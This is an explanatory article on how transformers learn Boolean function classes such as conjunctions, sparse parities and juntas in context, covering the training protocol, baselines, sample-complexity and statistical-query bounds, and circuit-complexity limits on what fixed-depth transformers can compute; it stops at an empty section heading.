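# In-context learning of Boolean functions and juntas by transformers

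## The task: inferring a hidden Boolean function from examples in a prompt

A Boolean function is a rule that maps a string of n bits to a single bit, called the string's label. For strings of five bits, the rule could be "give 1 when the second bit is 1 and the fifth is 0" or "give 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1." In in-context learning of Boolean functions, a model predicts the labels that a hidden Boolean function assigns to strings, using labelled strings in its prompt (its input sequence) while its weights stay fixed. Most of these experiments use a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. At each position in a sequence, a transformer makes a prediction from everything up to that point.

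Language models do something similar with ordinary text. Given a few French words with their English translations and then another French word, a model such as GPT-3 can supply the missing translation. But its training text contained a lot of French, so this success doesn't show whether the model learned anything from the examples or only recognized a task it could already do. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training small transformers only on synthetic learning problems over real numbers. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2024, first circulated in 2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, applied the idea to bits. An experimenter who chooses the class of possible rules can also ask how well the best learner could do on the same examples, and compare the transformer's accuracy with that.

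A small case shows what the task involves. Write $x_i$ for the i-th bit, and let the hidden function be "$x_2$ and not $x_5$". A prompt with four examples and a query could be this:

| Position | String | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11010 | 1 |
| 2 | 01100 | 1 |
| 3 | 11011 | 0 |
| 4 | 10010 | 0 |
| query | 01010 | ? |

Whether the four examples determine the answer depends on what the learner may assume about the rule. There are 32 strings of five bits, so there are $2^{32}$ Boolean functions on them, about 4.3 billion. Four labels fix four of the 32 outputs, which leaves $2^{28}$ functions consistent with the examples, and exactly half of those give the query a 1. Without some assumption about the rule, the examples therefore provide no information about the label of a new string.

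Now suppose the rule is an AND of some bits or their negations. Bits 1, 3 and 4 each differ between the two strings with label 1, so none of them can be in the rule. The third example rules out "$x_2$" alone and the rule that always gives 1, and the fourth rules out "not $x_5$" alone. Of the 243 possible functions, only "$x_2$ AND not $x_5$" remains, and it gives the query a 1. If the rule is instead an XOR of some subset of the bits, two subsets fit all four examples, {2, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}, and they give the query different labels. The task therefore includes the function class, meaning the set of functions from which the hidden one is drawn and the probability of drawing each.

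### The training protocol

In the protocol of Garg and colleagues the experimenter fixes two distributions, $D_F$ over functions and $D_X$ over inputs. To make one training prompt, a program draws a function f from $D_F$, draws m inputs independently from $D_X$, computes the m labels, and interleaves inputs and labels into a single sequence. The next prompt gets a new function and new inputs. Write $P_k^{(i)}$ for the part of prompt i that ends with its k-th input:

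$$P_k^{(i)} = \big(x_1, f_i(x_1), \ldots, x_{k-1}, f_i(x_{k-1}), x_k\big)$$

The model M must predict $f_i(x_k)$ from this prefix, and over N prompts training minimises

$$L(M) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,\sum_{k=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_i(x_k),\, M(P_k^{(i)})\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a single prediction. Garg and colleagues used squared error, which suits real-valued outputs. For bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues used cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The loss does not include predictions of the next input, which is random.

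The inner sum weights every position equally, including the first, where the model has seen no examples and can only use how common each label is. A model lowers this loss by making the best use of each further example. The optimal learner, which weights every function in the class by its prior probability and its fit to the examples so far, has the lowest expected loss. Bhattamishra and colleagues tabulate accuracy at the last position only, averaged over 1,280 test prompts.

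A learned linear map turns each string into a single vector before it enters the transformer. Seventy labelled strings take up 140 positions, one for each string and one for each label. Because each position has access only to earlier ones, a single pass through the network yields all seventy predictions. Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with about 9.5 million parameters for 500,000 steps, using 64 new prompts at each step. Here, "training from scratch on prompts" means that the network starts from random weights and is never trained on text. The protocol is still in use. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) applies the same position-averaged loss to sparse parities, which are defined below.

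This task differs from ordinary supervised learning, where one function labels all of the data and the trained parameters hold that function (learning in the weights). Here each prompt is a separate learning problem, with its own training set (the first k − 1 examples) and its own test point. Because the function changes from prompt to prompt, the weights can't just store a single function. If training succeeds, they hold a procedure for turning examples into predictions. Researchers call such a set-up meta-learning, or learning to learn.

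Garg and colleagues say that a model learns a class in context up to $\varepsilon$ if its average error on prompts from the two distributions is at most $\varepsilon$. Bhattamishra and colleagues require that, with high probability over the draw of f, the chance of a wrong label stay below $\varepsilon$ once the prompt holds enough examples, where the number needed may vary with the class. Both definitions concern only predictions, so two models that run quite different procedures could satisfy them equally well.

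### The function classes

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on a range of classes of Boolean functions that learning theorists had studied for decades. In the table, a literal is a variable or its negation, ∧ is AND, ∨ is OR, ¬ is NOT and ⊕ is XOR.

| Class | Rule | Example | Number of functions on n bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | AND of some literals | x1 ∧ ¬x4 ∧ x9 | 3ⁿ |
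| Disjunctions | OR of some literals | x1 ∨ ¬x4 ∨ x9 | 3ⁿ |
| 3-term DNF | OR of three conjunctions | (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ (¬x3 ∧ x5) ∨ (x4 ∧ ¬x6) | at most 27ⁿ |
| 3-clause CNF | AND of three disjunctions | (x1 ∨ x2) ∧ (¬x3 ∨ x5) ∧ (x4 ∨ ¬x6) | at most 27ⁿ |
| Majority of a subset | 1 if more than half of the chosen bits are 1 | at least two of x2, x4, x5 | 2ⁿ |
| Threshold functions (small whole-number weights) | 1 if a weighted sum of the bits exceeds a bound | x1 + x2 − x3 > 0, with bits read as ±1 | of order 3ⁿ or more |
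| Parities | XOR of a subset | x2 ⊕ x4 ⊕ x5 | 2ⁿ |
| Parity-(n,k), the sparse parities | XOR of exactly k bits | x3 ⊕ x8, for k = 2 | n choose k |

Conjunctions are the easiest to count because each variable appears plain, appears negated or is absent. DNF and CNF stand for disjunctive and conjunctive normal form. Learning theorists conjecture that DNFs with no limit on the number of terms are computationally hard to learn, so the experiments use at most three terms, for which efficient algorithms exist. Threshold functions come in two versions. The first uses 28 bits, weights of −1, 0 or 1, and a bound between −3 and 3. The second, which Bhattamishra and colleagues call integer halfspaces, uses 20 bits, allows larger whole-number weights and fixes the bound at 0.5.

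A class includes the probabilities of its functions, so how the functions are drawn matters too. For conjunctions and disjunctions, each variable is included with a 30 per cent chance and negated half the time, so a typical rule on 28 bits has eight or nine literals. The subsets for majority are drawn the same way, but without negations. Parities are drawn uniformly from their class, so a parity on 20 bits involves about ten of them.

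Another class, the k-juntas, includes many of these. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio (2003), in *Learning Juntas*, call a variable relevant to f if two inputs that differ only in that bit have different labels. A k-junta is a Boolean function with at most k relevant variables. To specify one, it is enough to give its relevant variables and a truth table over them, which has at most $2^k$ entries. For the simplest case, k = 1, O'Donnell (2021), in his textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, counts 2n + 2 functions: the n single variables, their n negations and the two constants.

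A sparse parity, a disjunction of k literals and a majority of k bits are all k-juntas. They can share the same relevant variables and differ only in the truth table, as three functions of x2, x4 and x5 show:

| x2 x4 x5 | Parity | Disjunction | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
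| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three remain 3-juntas whether the full string has five bits or five hundred. But they are very different to learn from, partly because, as the columns show, they differ in how often flipping one bit changes the label. Flipping any bit in any row changes the parity, but it changes the disjunction only if the flip leads into or out of the row 000. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, measure this by average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the label, averaged over all inputs. The average sensitivity of a k-junta is at most k, and the parity of k bits reaches this maximum. In the table above, it is 3 for the parity, 1.5 for the majority and 0.75 for the disjunction.

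Conjunctions, disjunctions and majorities are also threshold functions, but the XOR of two bits is not. Every k-junta is a DNF with at most $2^k$ terms, one for each row of its truth table that gives 1. In the other direction, Mossel and colleagues note that a DNF with k terms agrees with some junta on roughly $k \log(k/\varepsilon)$ variables on all but an $\varepsilon$ fraction of uniformly random strings. The 28-bit conjunctions have eight or nine relevant variables, so they are not sparse in this sense. Neither are the majorities, although Bhattamishra and colleagues label that class "sparse majority". Their only sparse classes are the parities of two or three bits and a class of disjunctions with at most three variables out of 50.

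One of their tasks has no hidden function. The first examples have random labels, and each later string takes the label of the most similar string before it. A model can do well only by searching for the nearest neighbour, so this task, unlike the function classes, tests for one particular algorithm.

### What bits make possible

For linear functions, Garg and colleagues could compare their transformer with a known optimum, least squares. For decision trees and small neural networks, they had only standard training methods as baselines. Their transformer beat the baselines for trees, which shows that such methods can fall short of the optimum. A Boolean class is finite, so its optimal learner always has an exact definition. For a small class, a computer can run that learner by brute force, eliminating every function that contradicts an example. The class of conjunctions on 28 bits has over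 22 trillion members, too many for brute force, but classical algorithms come close to the optimum. Bhattamishra and colleagues concede that the optimal algorithm may not be known for every class they use.

Researchers can also type bits into a language model as a list of 0s and 1s, which lets them test a pretrained model and one trained from scratch on the same learning problem.

Finite classes also let one check directly whether a model could have memorised the answers. Garg and colleagues had to argue indirectly that their model had not memorised linear functions. It was trained on 32 million of them, and the best-fitting one would still have given an expected error of about 0.2 on a new problem, whereas the model's error was below 0.001. For conjunctions, a run of 20,000 steps with 64 prompts each draws about 1.3 million functions out of the 22 trillion, so a test function will almost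 never have appeared in training.

For sparse classes, a run of that length would repeat the same functions. Parity-(10,2) has 45 functions, and the run would draw each about 28,000 times. Bhattamishra and colleagues chose 50 bits for their sparse disjunctions so as to have at least a million functions, but there are only 161,801 distinct disjunctions of at most three literals on 50 bits, and the run would draw each about eight times. In such classes, a fresh test prompt pairs new strings with a function already used in training. Testing on functions kept out of every training prompt is stricter.

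### Baselines

An accuracy of 80 per cent means little until one knows what a crude method would score. Bhattamishra and colleagues set four baselines beside their models, of which the first three come from simple formulas:

- The null classifier always gives 0. Its accuracy is just the share of strings with that label.
- The averaging estimator computes $\hat{w} = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<k} x_i y_i$, the mean product of input and label, and scores the query by $\hat{w} \cdot x_k$. It picks up any tendency of a single bit to go with the label.
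- The nearest-neighbour baseline goes by the labels of the most similar earlier strings. The plotted version averages over three of them; the simplest version copies the label of the closest.
- A feedforward network with one hidden layer trains on the prompt's own m − 1 examples and then labels the last string. The reported figure comes from the best of several widths, optimisers and learning rates.

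On the five-bit prompt, the nearest-neighbour baseline gets one query right and another wrong. The query 01010 differs in one bit from the first example, which has label 1, and copying that label gives the right answer without using the rule. The closest example to the query 01101 is 01100, which also has label 1, but the two strings differ in x5, and the correct label is 0. The baseline can fail in this way because it gives every bit equal weight, even when the hidden function depends on only a few. Averaging fails when the hidden function is the XOR of two or more bits, because on uniformly random strings that XOR is uncorrelated with every single bit, which leaves the estimator no signal to use.

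Comparisons with the feedforward network need more care, because the network is trained from scratch on each prompt's examples, while the transformer has already been trained on the function class. When a transformer does better than the network on conjunctions, some of its advantage may come from that earlier training on conjunctions.

### Rebalanced inputs

For most classes, each input bit is 0 or 1 with equal chance. This is impractical for conjunctions, because a conjunction of eight literals is true of only one random string in 256. The null classifier would score above 99 per cent, and a transformer could match it by giving the same answer every time. Bhattamishra and colleagues therefore draw the strings uniformly, pick 30 per cent of them, and overwrite bits in those until the hidden conjunction is true. For disjunctions, they overwrite bits until the rule is false. The null classifier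 then scores about 70 per cent, so a transformer that learns the rule can score noticeably higher.

This change makes the inputs depend on the hidden function, which the original protocol rules out. Across prompts, the overall proportion of 0s and 1s stays the same, as Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, because plain and negated literals are equally common. Within a single prompt, however, the proportion can shift for the relevant bits. If the hidden conjunction contains x7, then x7 is 1 in all of the altered strings and in half of the others, or 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an irrelevant bit. In a prompt of 70 strings, that is about 45 ones instead of 35, with a chance fluctuation of around four. The strings therefore give some evidence about which variables are relevant, even without the labels.

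A transformer trained on thousands of such prompts could learn to use the hint in the input strings. The classical algorithm for conjunctions doesn't use it, because it only strikes out literals that a positive example contradicts, and the feedforward baseline cannot detect it. So a transformer might need fewer labelled examples than either without being better at learning from labels. The optimal learner for this task also uses the unlabelled strings as evidence. For parities, majorities and threshold functions, both labels are common enough on random strings, so the inputs stay uniform and independent of the hidden function.

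## Theory: how many examples and how much computation the task needs

### The optimal learner

The optimal learner gives each function f its prior probability $D_F(f)$ as a weight and sets that weight to zero once an example contradicts f. For a new string x, the probability that the label is 1 is then

$$p(x) = \frac{\sum_{f\ \text{fits}} D_F(f)\, f(x)}{\sum_{f\ \text{fits}} D_F(f)}$$

The optimal learner outputs p(x) if it is scored by cross-entropy, and if it is scored by accuracy, it answers 1 whenever p(x) is above one half. No predictor does better on average, because p(x) is the frequency of label 1 among all prompts that begin the same way. If a fraction $\eta$ of the labels were wrong, a function that disagreed with d of t labels would have weight $\eta^d(1-\eta)^{t-d}$ times its prior. For the rebalanced conjunction prompts, the weight also includes the probability of drawing the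 strings.

When all functions are equally likely, the optimal learner takes a majority vote among the functions that fit the examples so far. Each wrong vote rules out at least half of them. Parity-(10,2) has 45 functions, so the vote can be wrong at most five times in a prompt of any length, with at most 22, 11, 5, 2 and then 1 function left after each mistake.

For parities, one can also calculate how quickly examples rule out the wrong functions. The XOR of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two subsets, and on a uniformly random string it equals 1 with probability 1/2. Each example therefore eliminates a given wrong parity with probability 1/2, independently of the other examples. If there are N candidate parities, the expected number of wrong ones still consistent with t examples is $(N-1)/2^t$. Since a label carries at most one bit of information,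 no learner can reliably identify the function with fewer than $\log_2 N$ examples.

| Class | Functions | Minimum from counting bits | Examples that leave about 0.01 wrong survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity-(10,2) | 45 | 6 | 12 |
| Parity-(20,3) | 1,140 | 11 | 17 |
| All parities on 20 bits | 1,048,576 | 20 | 27 |

In general, the number of examples needed to learn a sparse parity grows like $k \log n$ (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022, *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*). The parity prompts of Bhattamishra and colleagues contain 140 strings, several times what each of these classes requires. The optimal learner is almost always right at the last position, so accuracy there can show whether a procedure works but not how close it is to optimal. Measuring that closeness requires the whole curve of accuracy against the number of examples.

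For the full class of parities on 20 bits, the best possible accuracy stays near 50 per cent for the first 15 examples, then rises above 99 per cent after 27. If the query is an XOR of some earlier strings, its label is the XOR of their labels. Otherwise, exactly half of the parities consistent with the examples give it a 1, and the optimal learner can only guess. Fifteen strings generate at most $2^{15}$ of the $2^{20}$ possible queries, or one in 32, which keeps the best possible accuracy below 52 per cent. A transformer at chance for the first 15 positions would therefore be close to optimal there.

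### Conjunctions and Valiant's elimination algorithm

A general counting argument is too crude for conjunctions. A function that errs on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of strings fits t random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^t$. Summing this bound over all $3^{28}$ conjunctions on 28 bits guarantees an error below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, only after about 675 examples, but the prompts hold 70. The sum is loose because it counts trillions of nearly identical functions as separate chances of failure.

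A particular algorithm gives a much better figure. Bhattamishra and colleagues take it from Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), and they chose the sizes of their conjunction prompts with its needs in mind, which grow in proportion to n. It runs as follows:

1. Start with the AND of all 2n literals, each variable and its negation.
2. For every example with label 1, strike out each literal that is false on that string.
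3. Ignore the examples with label 0.
4. Give a new string the label 1 only if all remaining literals are true on it.

On the five-bit prompt of the previous section, the first string, 11010, leaves x1, x2, ¬x3, x4 and ¬x5. The second, 01100, eliminates x1, ¬x3 and x4, which leaves the correct rule, "x2 AND ¬x5", after two examples. The algorithm reaches this rule while other conjunctions, such as "x2" alone, still fit, because it always holds the most restrictive conjunction that fits the positive examples. No positive example eliminates a literal of the true rule, so the algorithm can err only by answering 0 when the right answer is 1.

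A typical 28-bit conjunction in these experiments leaves out about 20 variables. After the first positive example, the algorithm still keeps one literal for each of these variables. Each further positive example makes each such literal false with probability 1/2, and the algorithm then removes it. After p positive examples, the expected number of wrongly kept literals is $20/2^{p-1}$. For p = 5 this is 1.25, and the algorithm still misclassifies almost half of the positive strings. For p = 10 it is about 0.04, and the error on positive strings falls to about 2 per cent. About 30 per cent of the strings are positive, so getting ten positive examples takes about 33 strings, nearly half of a 70-string prompt.

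The optimal learner needs somewhat fewer examples than elimination because it weights each literal not yet ruled out by the probability that it belongs to the rule, whereas elimination treats all of them as certain. At the 30 per cent inclusion rate, a variable that has had the same value in three positive examples belongs to the rule with probability 0.15/(0.15 + 0.7/8), or 63 per cent, counting only the positive examples. The difference between the two methods matters early in a prompt and disappears later, so a transformer that reaches perfect accuracy after 40 examples might be using either one, or neither.

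Parities are no harder to learn than conjunctions when difficulty is measured only by the number of examples needed. A random 20-bit parity takes 27 examples, and a 28-bit conjunction takes about 33.

### Juntas

A learner of k-juntas has to find the relevant variables and fill in the truth table. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ choices of k variables and $2^{2^k}$ tables, which for n = 10 and k = 3 makes 120 × 256 = 30,720 combinations. Some combinations give the same function because a table can ignore some of its variables, so there are 26,632 distinct functions. Each example's label gives at most one bit, so by counting bits alone, 15 examples might be enough.

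Besides identifying the three relevant bits, the learner has to see every row of the function's truth table on those bits. If one of the eight patterns hasn't appeared, its label could be 0 or 1, so two functions that differ only in that row both fit the examples. It takes about 22 random strings on average to see all eight patterns, and about 50 to see them all with 99 per cent probability.

Two different k-juntas disagree on at least a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all strings, which gives an upper limit on the number of examples needed. (Their difference is a polynomial of degree at most k in the bits, and a nonzero polynomial of that degree is nonzero on at least that fraction.) For k = 3, a wrong junta fits t examples with probability at most $(7/8)^t$, so with 10-bit strings, 111 examples bring the expected number of wrong juntas that fit them all below 0.01. The true requirement should be much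 nearer 50, since most wrong juntas disagree with the hidden one on far more than an eighth of the strings. Sample size depends mainly on k, since doubling the string length to 20 bits raises the upper limit only to 128 and doesn't change the coverage requirement.

A learner that knows the truth table in advance avoids most of this effort. If it can assume that the table is an XOR, as in Parity-(10,3), 14 examples are enough, and many of the patterns don't need to appear in them.

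### From examples to computation

The optimal learner's formula requires checking every function in the class against each example. This takes 45 checks per example for Parity-(10,2) and about a million for all parities on 20 bits. Such a search is impractical for conjunctions on 28 bits, but elimination needs only 56 separate checks, one for each literal.

For parities the shortcut is Gaussian elimination, the school method for linear equations. Let $s_i$ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if not. Each example is then a linear equation in the $s_i$, with addition modulo 2. The prompt from the previous section gives four:

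- 11010 has label 1: $s_1 + s_2 + s_4 = 1$
- 01100 has label 1: $s_2 + s_3 = 1$
- 11011 has label 0: $s_1 + s_2 + s_4 + s_5 = 0$
- 10010 has label 0: $s_1 + s_4 = 0$

Adding the first and third equations gives $s_5 = 1$. Adding the first and fourth gives $s_2 = 1$, and the second equation then gives $s_3 = 0$. The equations also require $s_1 = s_4$ but don't determine their shared value, so both {2, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5} fit. The query 01010 has the label $s_2 + s_4$, which the equations don't determine. The string 11110 would have the label $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 = 1$ under both subsets. For 20 bits and 27 examples, the method takes around ten thousand bit operations, and it solves both dense and sparse parities.

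Gaussian elimination does not use sparsity, however. With 17 examples of Parity-(20,3), the optimal learner almost always has a single candidate left, while the 17 equations in 20 unknowns have at least eight solutions. The learner must then find the one solution that uses exactly three bits, which is trivial at this size but may not be in general. *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) proves that learning a k-parity is W[1]-hard. Under a standard assumption, this rules out algorithms whose running time is a fixed polynomial in n times some function of k. The problem remains hard even if the learner may answer with any k-junta and needs only to beat 50 per cent accuracy. But this result concerns worst-case sets of examples, and the prompts contain random ones, usually in ample number.

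Wrong labels make parities harder to learn, because Gaussian elimination adds equations together and a single flipped label can spoil every later step. *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024) calls learning parities from random strings with noisy labels one of the longest-standing challenges in learning theory. For sparse noisy parities, trying every subset of k bits takes about $n^k$ steps. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) credits Gregory Valiant with the best algorithm then known, which takes roughly $n^{0.8k}$ steps. *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) gives an algorithm that takes about $n^{\omega k/3}$ steps, where $\omega$ is the exponent of fast matrix multiplication, currently about 2.37. At a fixed noise rate, the number of examples it uses grows only as $k \log n$.

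Part of this difficulty remains for juntas even when every label is correct. The simplest way to find relevant variables is to correlate each bit with the label, as the averaging estimator does. For the three truth tables of the previous section, with bits and labels written as ±1, the correlation between a relevant bit and the label is 1/2 for the majority, 1/4 for the disjunction and 0 for the parity. In the first two cases, about n averages reveal the variables. Mossel, O'Donnell and Servedio found a method that also handles cases like the parity. If a junta shows no correlation with any XOR of a moderate number of bits, it is a sum modulo 2 of ANDs of few bits each, and Gaussian elimination over all such small ANDs finds it. Balancing the running times of the correlation search and the elimination gives a total of about $n^{0.7k}$. Gregory Valiant later lowered this to about $n^{0.6k}$,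 but the exponent still grows in proportion to k. *Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* also restates the known result that a fast algorithm for sparse noisy parities would yield a similarly fast one for k-juntas.

The experimental tasks are still small enough to solve by exhaustive search. For n = 10 and k = 3, there are only 120 triples of variables to try. A learner can accept a triple if all example strings that agree on those three variables have the same label.

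### Learners that see only averages

The best-known hardness result for parities applies to learners restricted to the statistical query model, which Michael Kearns introduced. Such a learner submits a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q over the distribution, to within an error $\tau$ called the tolerance. It never receives individual examples, so it cannot use Gaussian elimination, which adds examples together.

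With labels written as ±1, any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part of the form $y \cdot h(x)$. The average of the second part is the correlation of h with the hidden parity. Different parities are uncorrelated with each other on uniform strings, and for such a family the squares of h's correlations sum to at most 1. So h can have a correlation of $\tau$ or more with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities. For all the others, the same answer is valid, and the query does not tell them apart. Barak and colleagues state the consequence for a learner that solves the (n, k)-parity problem with T queries:

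$$\frac{T}{\tau^2} \ge \Omega(n^k)$$

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant times". For parities of any size, the bound becomes exponential in n.

The experimental tasks are small enough that this bound requires few queries. An average over 139 examples has a sampling error of about $1/\sqrt{139}$, or 0.085, so $1/\tau^2$ is 139. A single query of that accuracy could in principle separate more candidates than the 45 in Parity-(10,2). Ignoring constants, Parity-(20,3) would need about eight queries, and all parities on 20 bits about 7,500. The restriction to averages begins to make learning harder only in the last case. Bhattamishra and colleagues make the related point that a gradient-based learner should succeed on Parity-(10,2) because the prompt holds more than $n^k = 100$ examples.

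Whether the bound applies to gradient descent at all depends on how precisely the computer calculates the gradients. A gradient is an average over a batch of examples, which makes it look like the answer to a statistical query. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, worked out when the resemblance holds. Let b be the batch size, $\rho$ the rounding error of each gradient entry (on a scale from −1 to 1), T the number of steps and p the number of parameters. If

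$$b\rho^2 > C\log(Tp/\delta)$$

for a certain constant C, statistical queries can imitate the training run, up to an extra error $\delta$, and the lower bound applies. If $\rho < 1/(8b)$, gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any algorithm that learns from examples, Gaussian elimination included. Between these two ranges the theorems leave the matter open.

The second result holds because the average of b yes-or-no values is a multiple of 1/b, so rounding a sufficiently accurate answer to the nearest multiple gives the exact count. A learner can query how many examples in a batch begin with a 1, then continue with longer prefixes on new batches until a single example matches. It reads off that example bit by bit, repeats the process to collect as many examples as it needs, and runs any algorithm on them.

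For a batch of 64, the second condition requires a rounding error below 1/512, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic easily meets. The first condition is hard to meet, because with ten million parameters, 20,000 steps, $\delta$ = 0.01 and C set to 1 for illustration, the rounding error would have to exceed about 0.7. So the statistical query bound doesn't prove that gradient descent with ordinary batches must fail on parities. The positive theorem doesn't guarantee success either, because it relies on a network and an initialisation built for the purpose. But in experiments with standard networks trained on one fixed parity, Barak and colleagues found that training times grew like $n^{O(k)}$, close to what the bound would require.

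In in-context learning, the bound might apply either to the training of the weights or to the procedure that the trained network runs on one prompt. Training has a single target, a map from prompts to labels that stays the same in every batch, so the argument about many uncorrelated candidates doesn't carry over to it. For the procedure, Bhattamishra and colleagues argue that a transformer would need exponentially many steps for parities if it learned in context by a gradient-based method. But attention gives the network access to each example separately, so nothing restricts it to averages. Even full gradient descent on the 139 examples escapes the restriction once the rounding error is below 1/1,112, by the theorem of Abbe and colleagues for a fixed sample.

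### A three-layer transformer for Parity-(10,2)

A direct way to find out whether a transformer can represent a solution is to build one. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (Edelman, Goel and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as a weighted average of vectors from the positions it can attend to. The head scores each of those positions against the current one, then normalises the scores into weights that sum to 1. In each layer, a small feedforward network then processes every position separately. Its hidden units compute r(z) = max(0, z).

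**Layer 1: compute all candidates.** At each string, the feedforward network computes the XOR of every pair of bits:

$$c_{ij} = r(x_i - x_j) + r(x_j - x_i)$$

This takes 90 hidden units and fills 45 coordinates of the vector at that position.

**Layer 2: compare with the label.** At each label y, a head puts all its weight on the position just before and copies the 45 XORs from there. The feedforward network then computes the agreement

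$$a_{ij} = 1 - r(c_{ij} - y) - r(y - c_{ij})$$

which is 1 if the candidate gives the correct label and 0 if not.

**Layer 3: average and vote.** At the query, a head spreads its weight equally over all earlier labels. Its output $A_{ij}$ is the fraction of examples that candidate {i, j} gets right. With the query's own XORs $c_{ij}$, still available from layer 1, the feedforward network computes one vote for label 1 and one for label 0:

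$$v^1_{ij} = r\big(c_{ij} - 139(1 - A_{ij})\big), \qquad v^0_{ij} = r\big(1 - c_{ij} - 139(1 - A_{ij})\big)$$

If the candidate fits every example, $A_{ij}$ is 1 and exactly one of the two votes is 1. There are at most 139 examples, so if the candidate fails on any of them, $1 - A_{ij}$ is at least 1/139 and both votes are 0. The output is the sum of all $v^1$ minus the sum of all $v^0$.

The sign of this output is the majority vote of the surviving parities. So from the second string on, the network makes the same predictions as the optimal learner, except when the vote is tied. Only the averaging in layer 3 needs care. The weight on positions other than labels must stay well below 1/139, which large enough scores ensure.

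Even a transformer restricted to averages can solve this task, because the averages $A_{ij}$ are 45 statistical queries answered in parallel. With this design, a larger search requires a wider network, but the number of layers stays at three. Parity-(20,3) needs 1,140 coordinates and about 3,420 hidden units in the first layer, which is wide for a small experimental model but not for a language model. The full class of parities on 20 bits would need over a million coordinates, too many for the design to be useful.

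Valiant's elimination algorithm fits the same pattern. For each of the 56 literals on 28 bits, a head can average how often the literal was false across the positive examples, and the next feedforward network drops every literal whose average is above zero. A conjunction on 28 bits takes 56 parallel checks, while Parity-(10,2) takes 45. Trained transformers learn conjunctions but stay near chance on Parity-(10,2), so a lack of capacity can't explain the failure. One difference is that the network can read whether a literal is true directly from the input but must first compute the pairwise XORs, which don't help until later layers use them.

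### Depth and Gaussian elimination

To learn the class of all parities on 20 bits, a transformer would need a better method than working through a list of candidates. Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that it cannot use Gaussian elimination, because transformers process their inputs in parallel and the algorithm "is not parallelizable". The textbook procedure is indeed sequential, since it clears one variable at a time and each step uses the results of the last, but the problem it solves can be parallelized.

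Computing the rank of a table is enough to predict a label. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a sum of others. The table has one row for each example, containing the string followed by its label, and a last row for the query, first with label 0 and then with label 1. If the examples determine the answer, only the correct label leaves the rank unchanged when the query is added. Ketan Mulmuley proved in 1987 that parallel machines can compute the rank of a matrix over any field, including the field of two elements, in about $\log^2 n$ steps with polynomially many processors. This places the problem in NC, the class of problems that parallel machines solve very fast.

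A fixed number of layers limits what a transformer can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, compare transformers with threshold circuits, networks of gates that each test whether at least (or at most) a given number of their inputs are 1. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed depth and a size polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer whose numbers have about log N bits, for an input of N tokens, can solve only problems in TC⁰. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision. Conversely, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers of constant depth and logarithmic precision can solve every problem in uniform TC⁰ if they get polynomially many pause tokens, blank positions that give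 extra room for computation.

A constant-depth threshold circuit can compute the XOR of any number of bits by counting the ones. For any fixed k, it can also test all $\binom{n}{k}$ candidate parities against all the examples in parallel, and do the same for the candidate variable sets of a k-junta. Sparse parities and juntas are therefore in TC⁰ for strings of any length.

In-context learning of the full class of parities is probably outside TC⁰. Buntrock, Damm, Hertrampf and Meinel showed in 1992 that linear algebra modulo 2 is complete for the class ⊕L, which contains every problem a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. If linear algebra modulo 2 were in TC⁰, all of those problems would be too, which few complexity theorists expect. But nobody has proved that TC⁰ and ⊕L differ. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*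 (2026) still states such limits as conditional on a separation between complexity classes.

Solving a plain linear system Ax = b is in NC, so it can't be P-complete, or as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time, unless NC equals P. Merrill and Sabharwal call it P-complete and list it among the problems beyond transformers, but the version known to be P-complete also requires the solution to be non-negative, which makes it linear programming. Their listing therefore doesn't provide stronger evidence for parities, and the conditional argument there has to rely on ⊕L.

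Such limits also concern growing inputs and exact answers. Merrill and Sabharwal stress that a transformer may easily solve a hard problem when the input is short. For strings of 20 bits, the TC⁰ limit rules out no function, and $\log^2 20$ is about 19, so the fast parallel algorithm has no obvious advantage over 20 ordinary elimination steps. In the simplest design, a transformer would use one layer per bit. In layer j, every position with a 1 in bit j would find the earliest unused example that also has a 1 there and XOR that example into its own row. The query comes last, so it can use all the examples. This takes about 20 layers, plus one or two to join strings with labels. Bhattamishra and colleagues tried depths from 1 to 16, so their deepest model was too shallow for this design, though a wider network might combine several steps in one layer. The bound also assumes a single pass through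 the network. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a model falls outside their formal set-up if it can write down partial results and read them back before it answers.

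## Training on random examples: which function classes transformers learn

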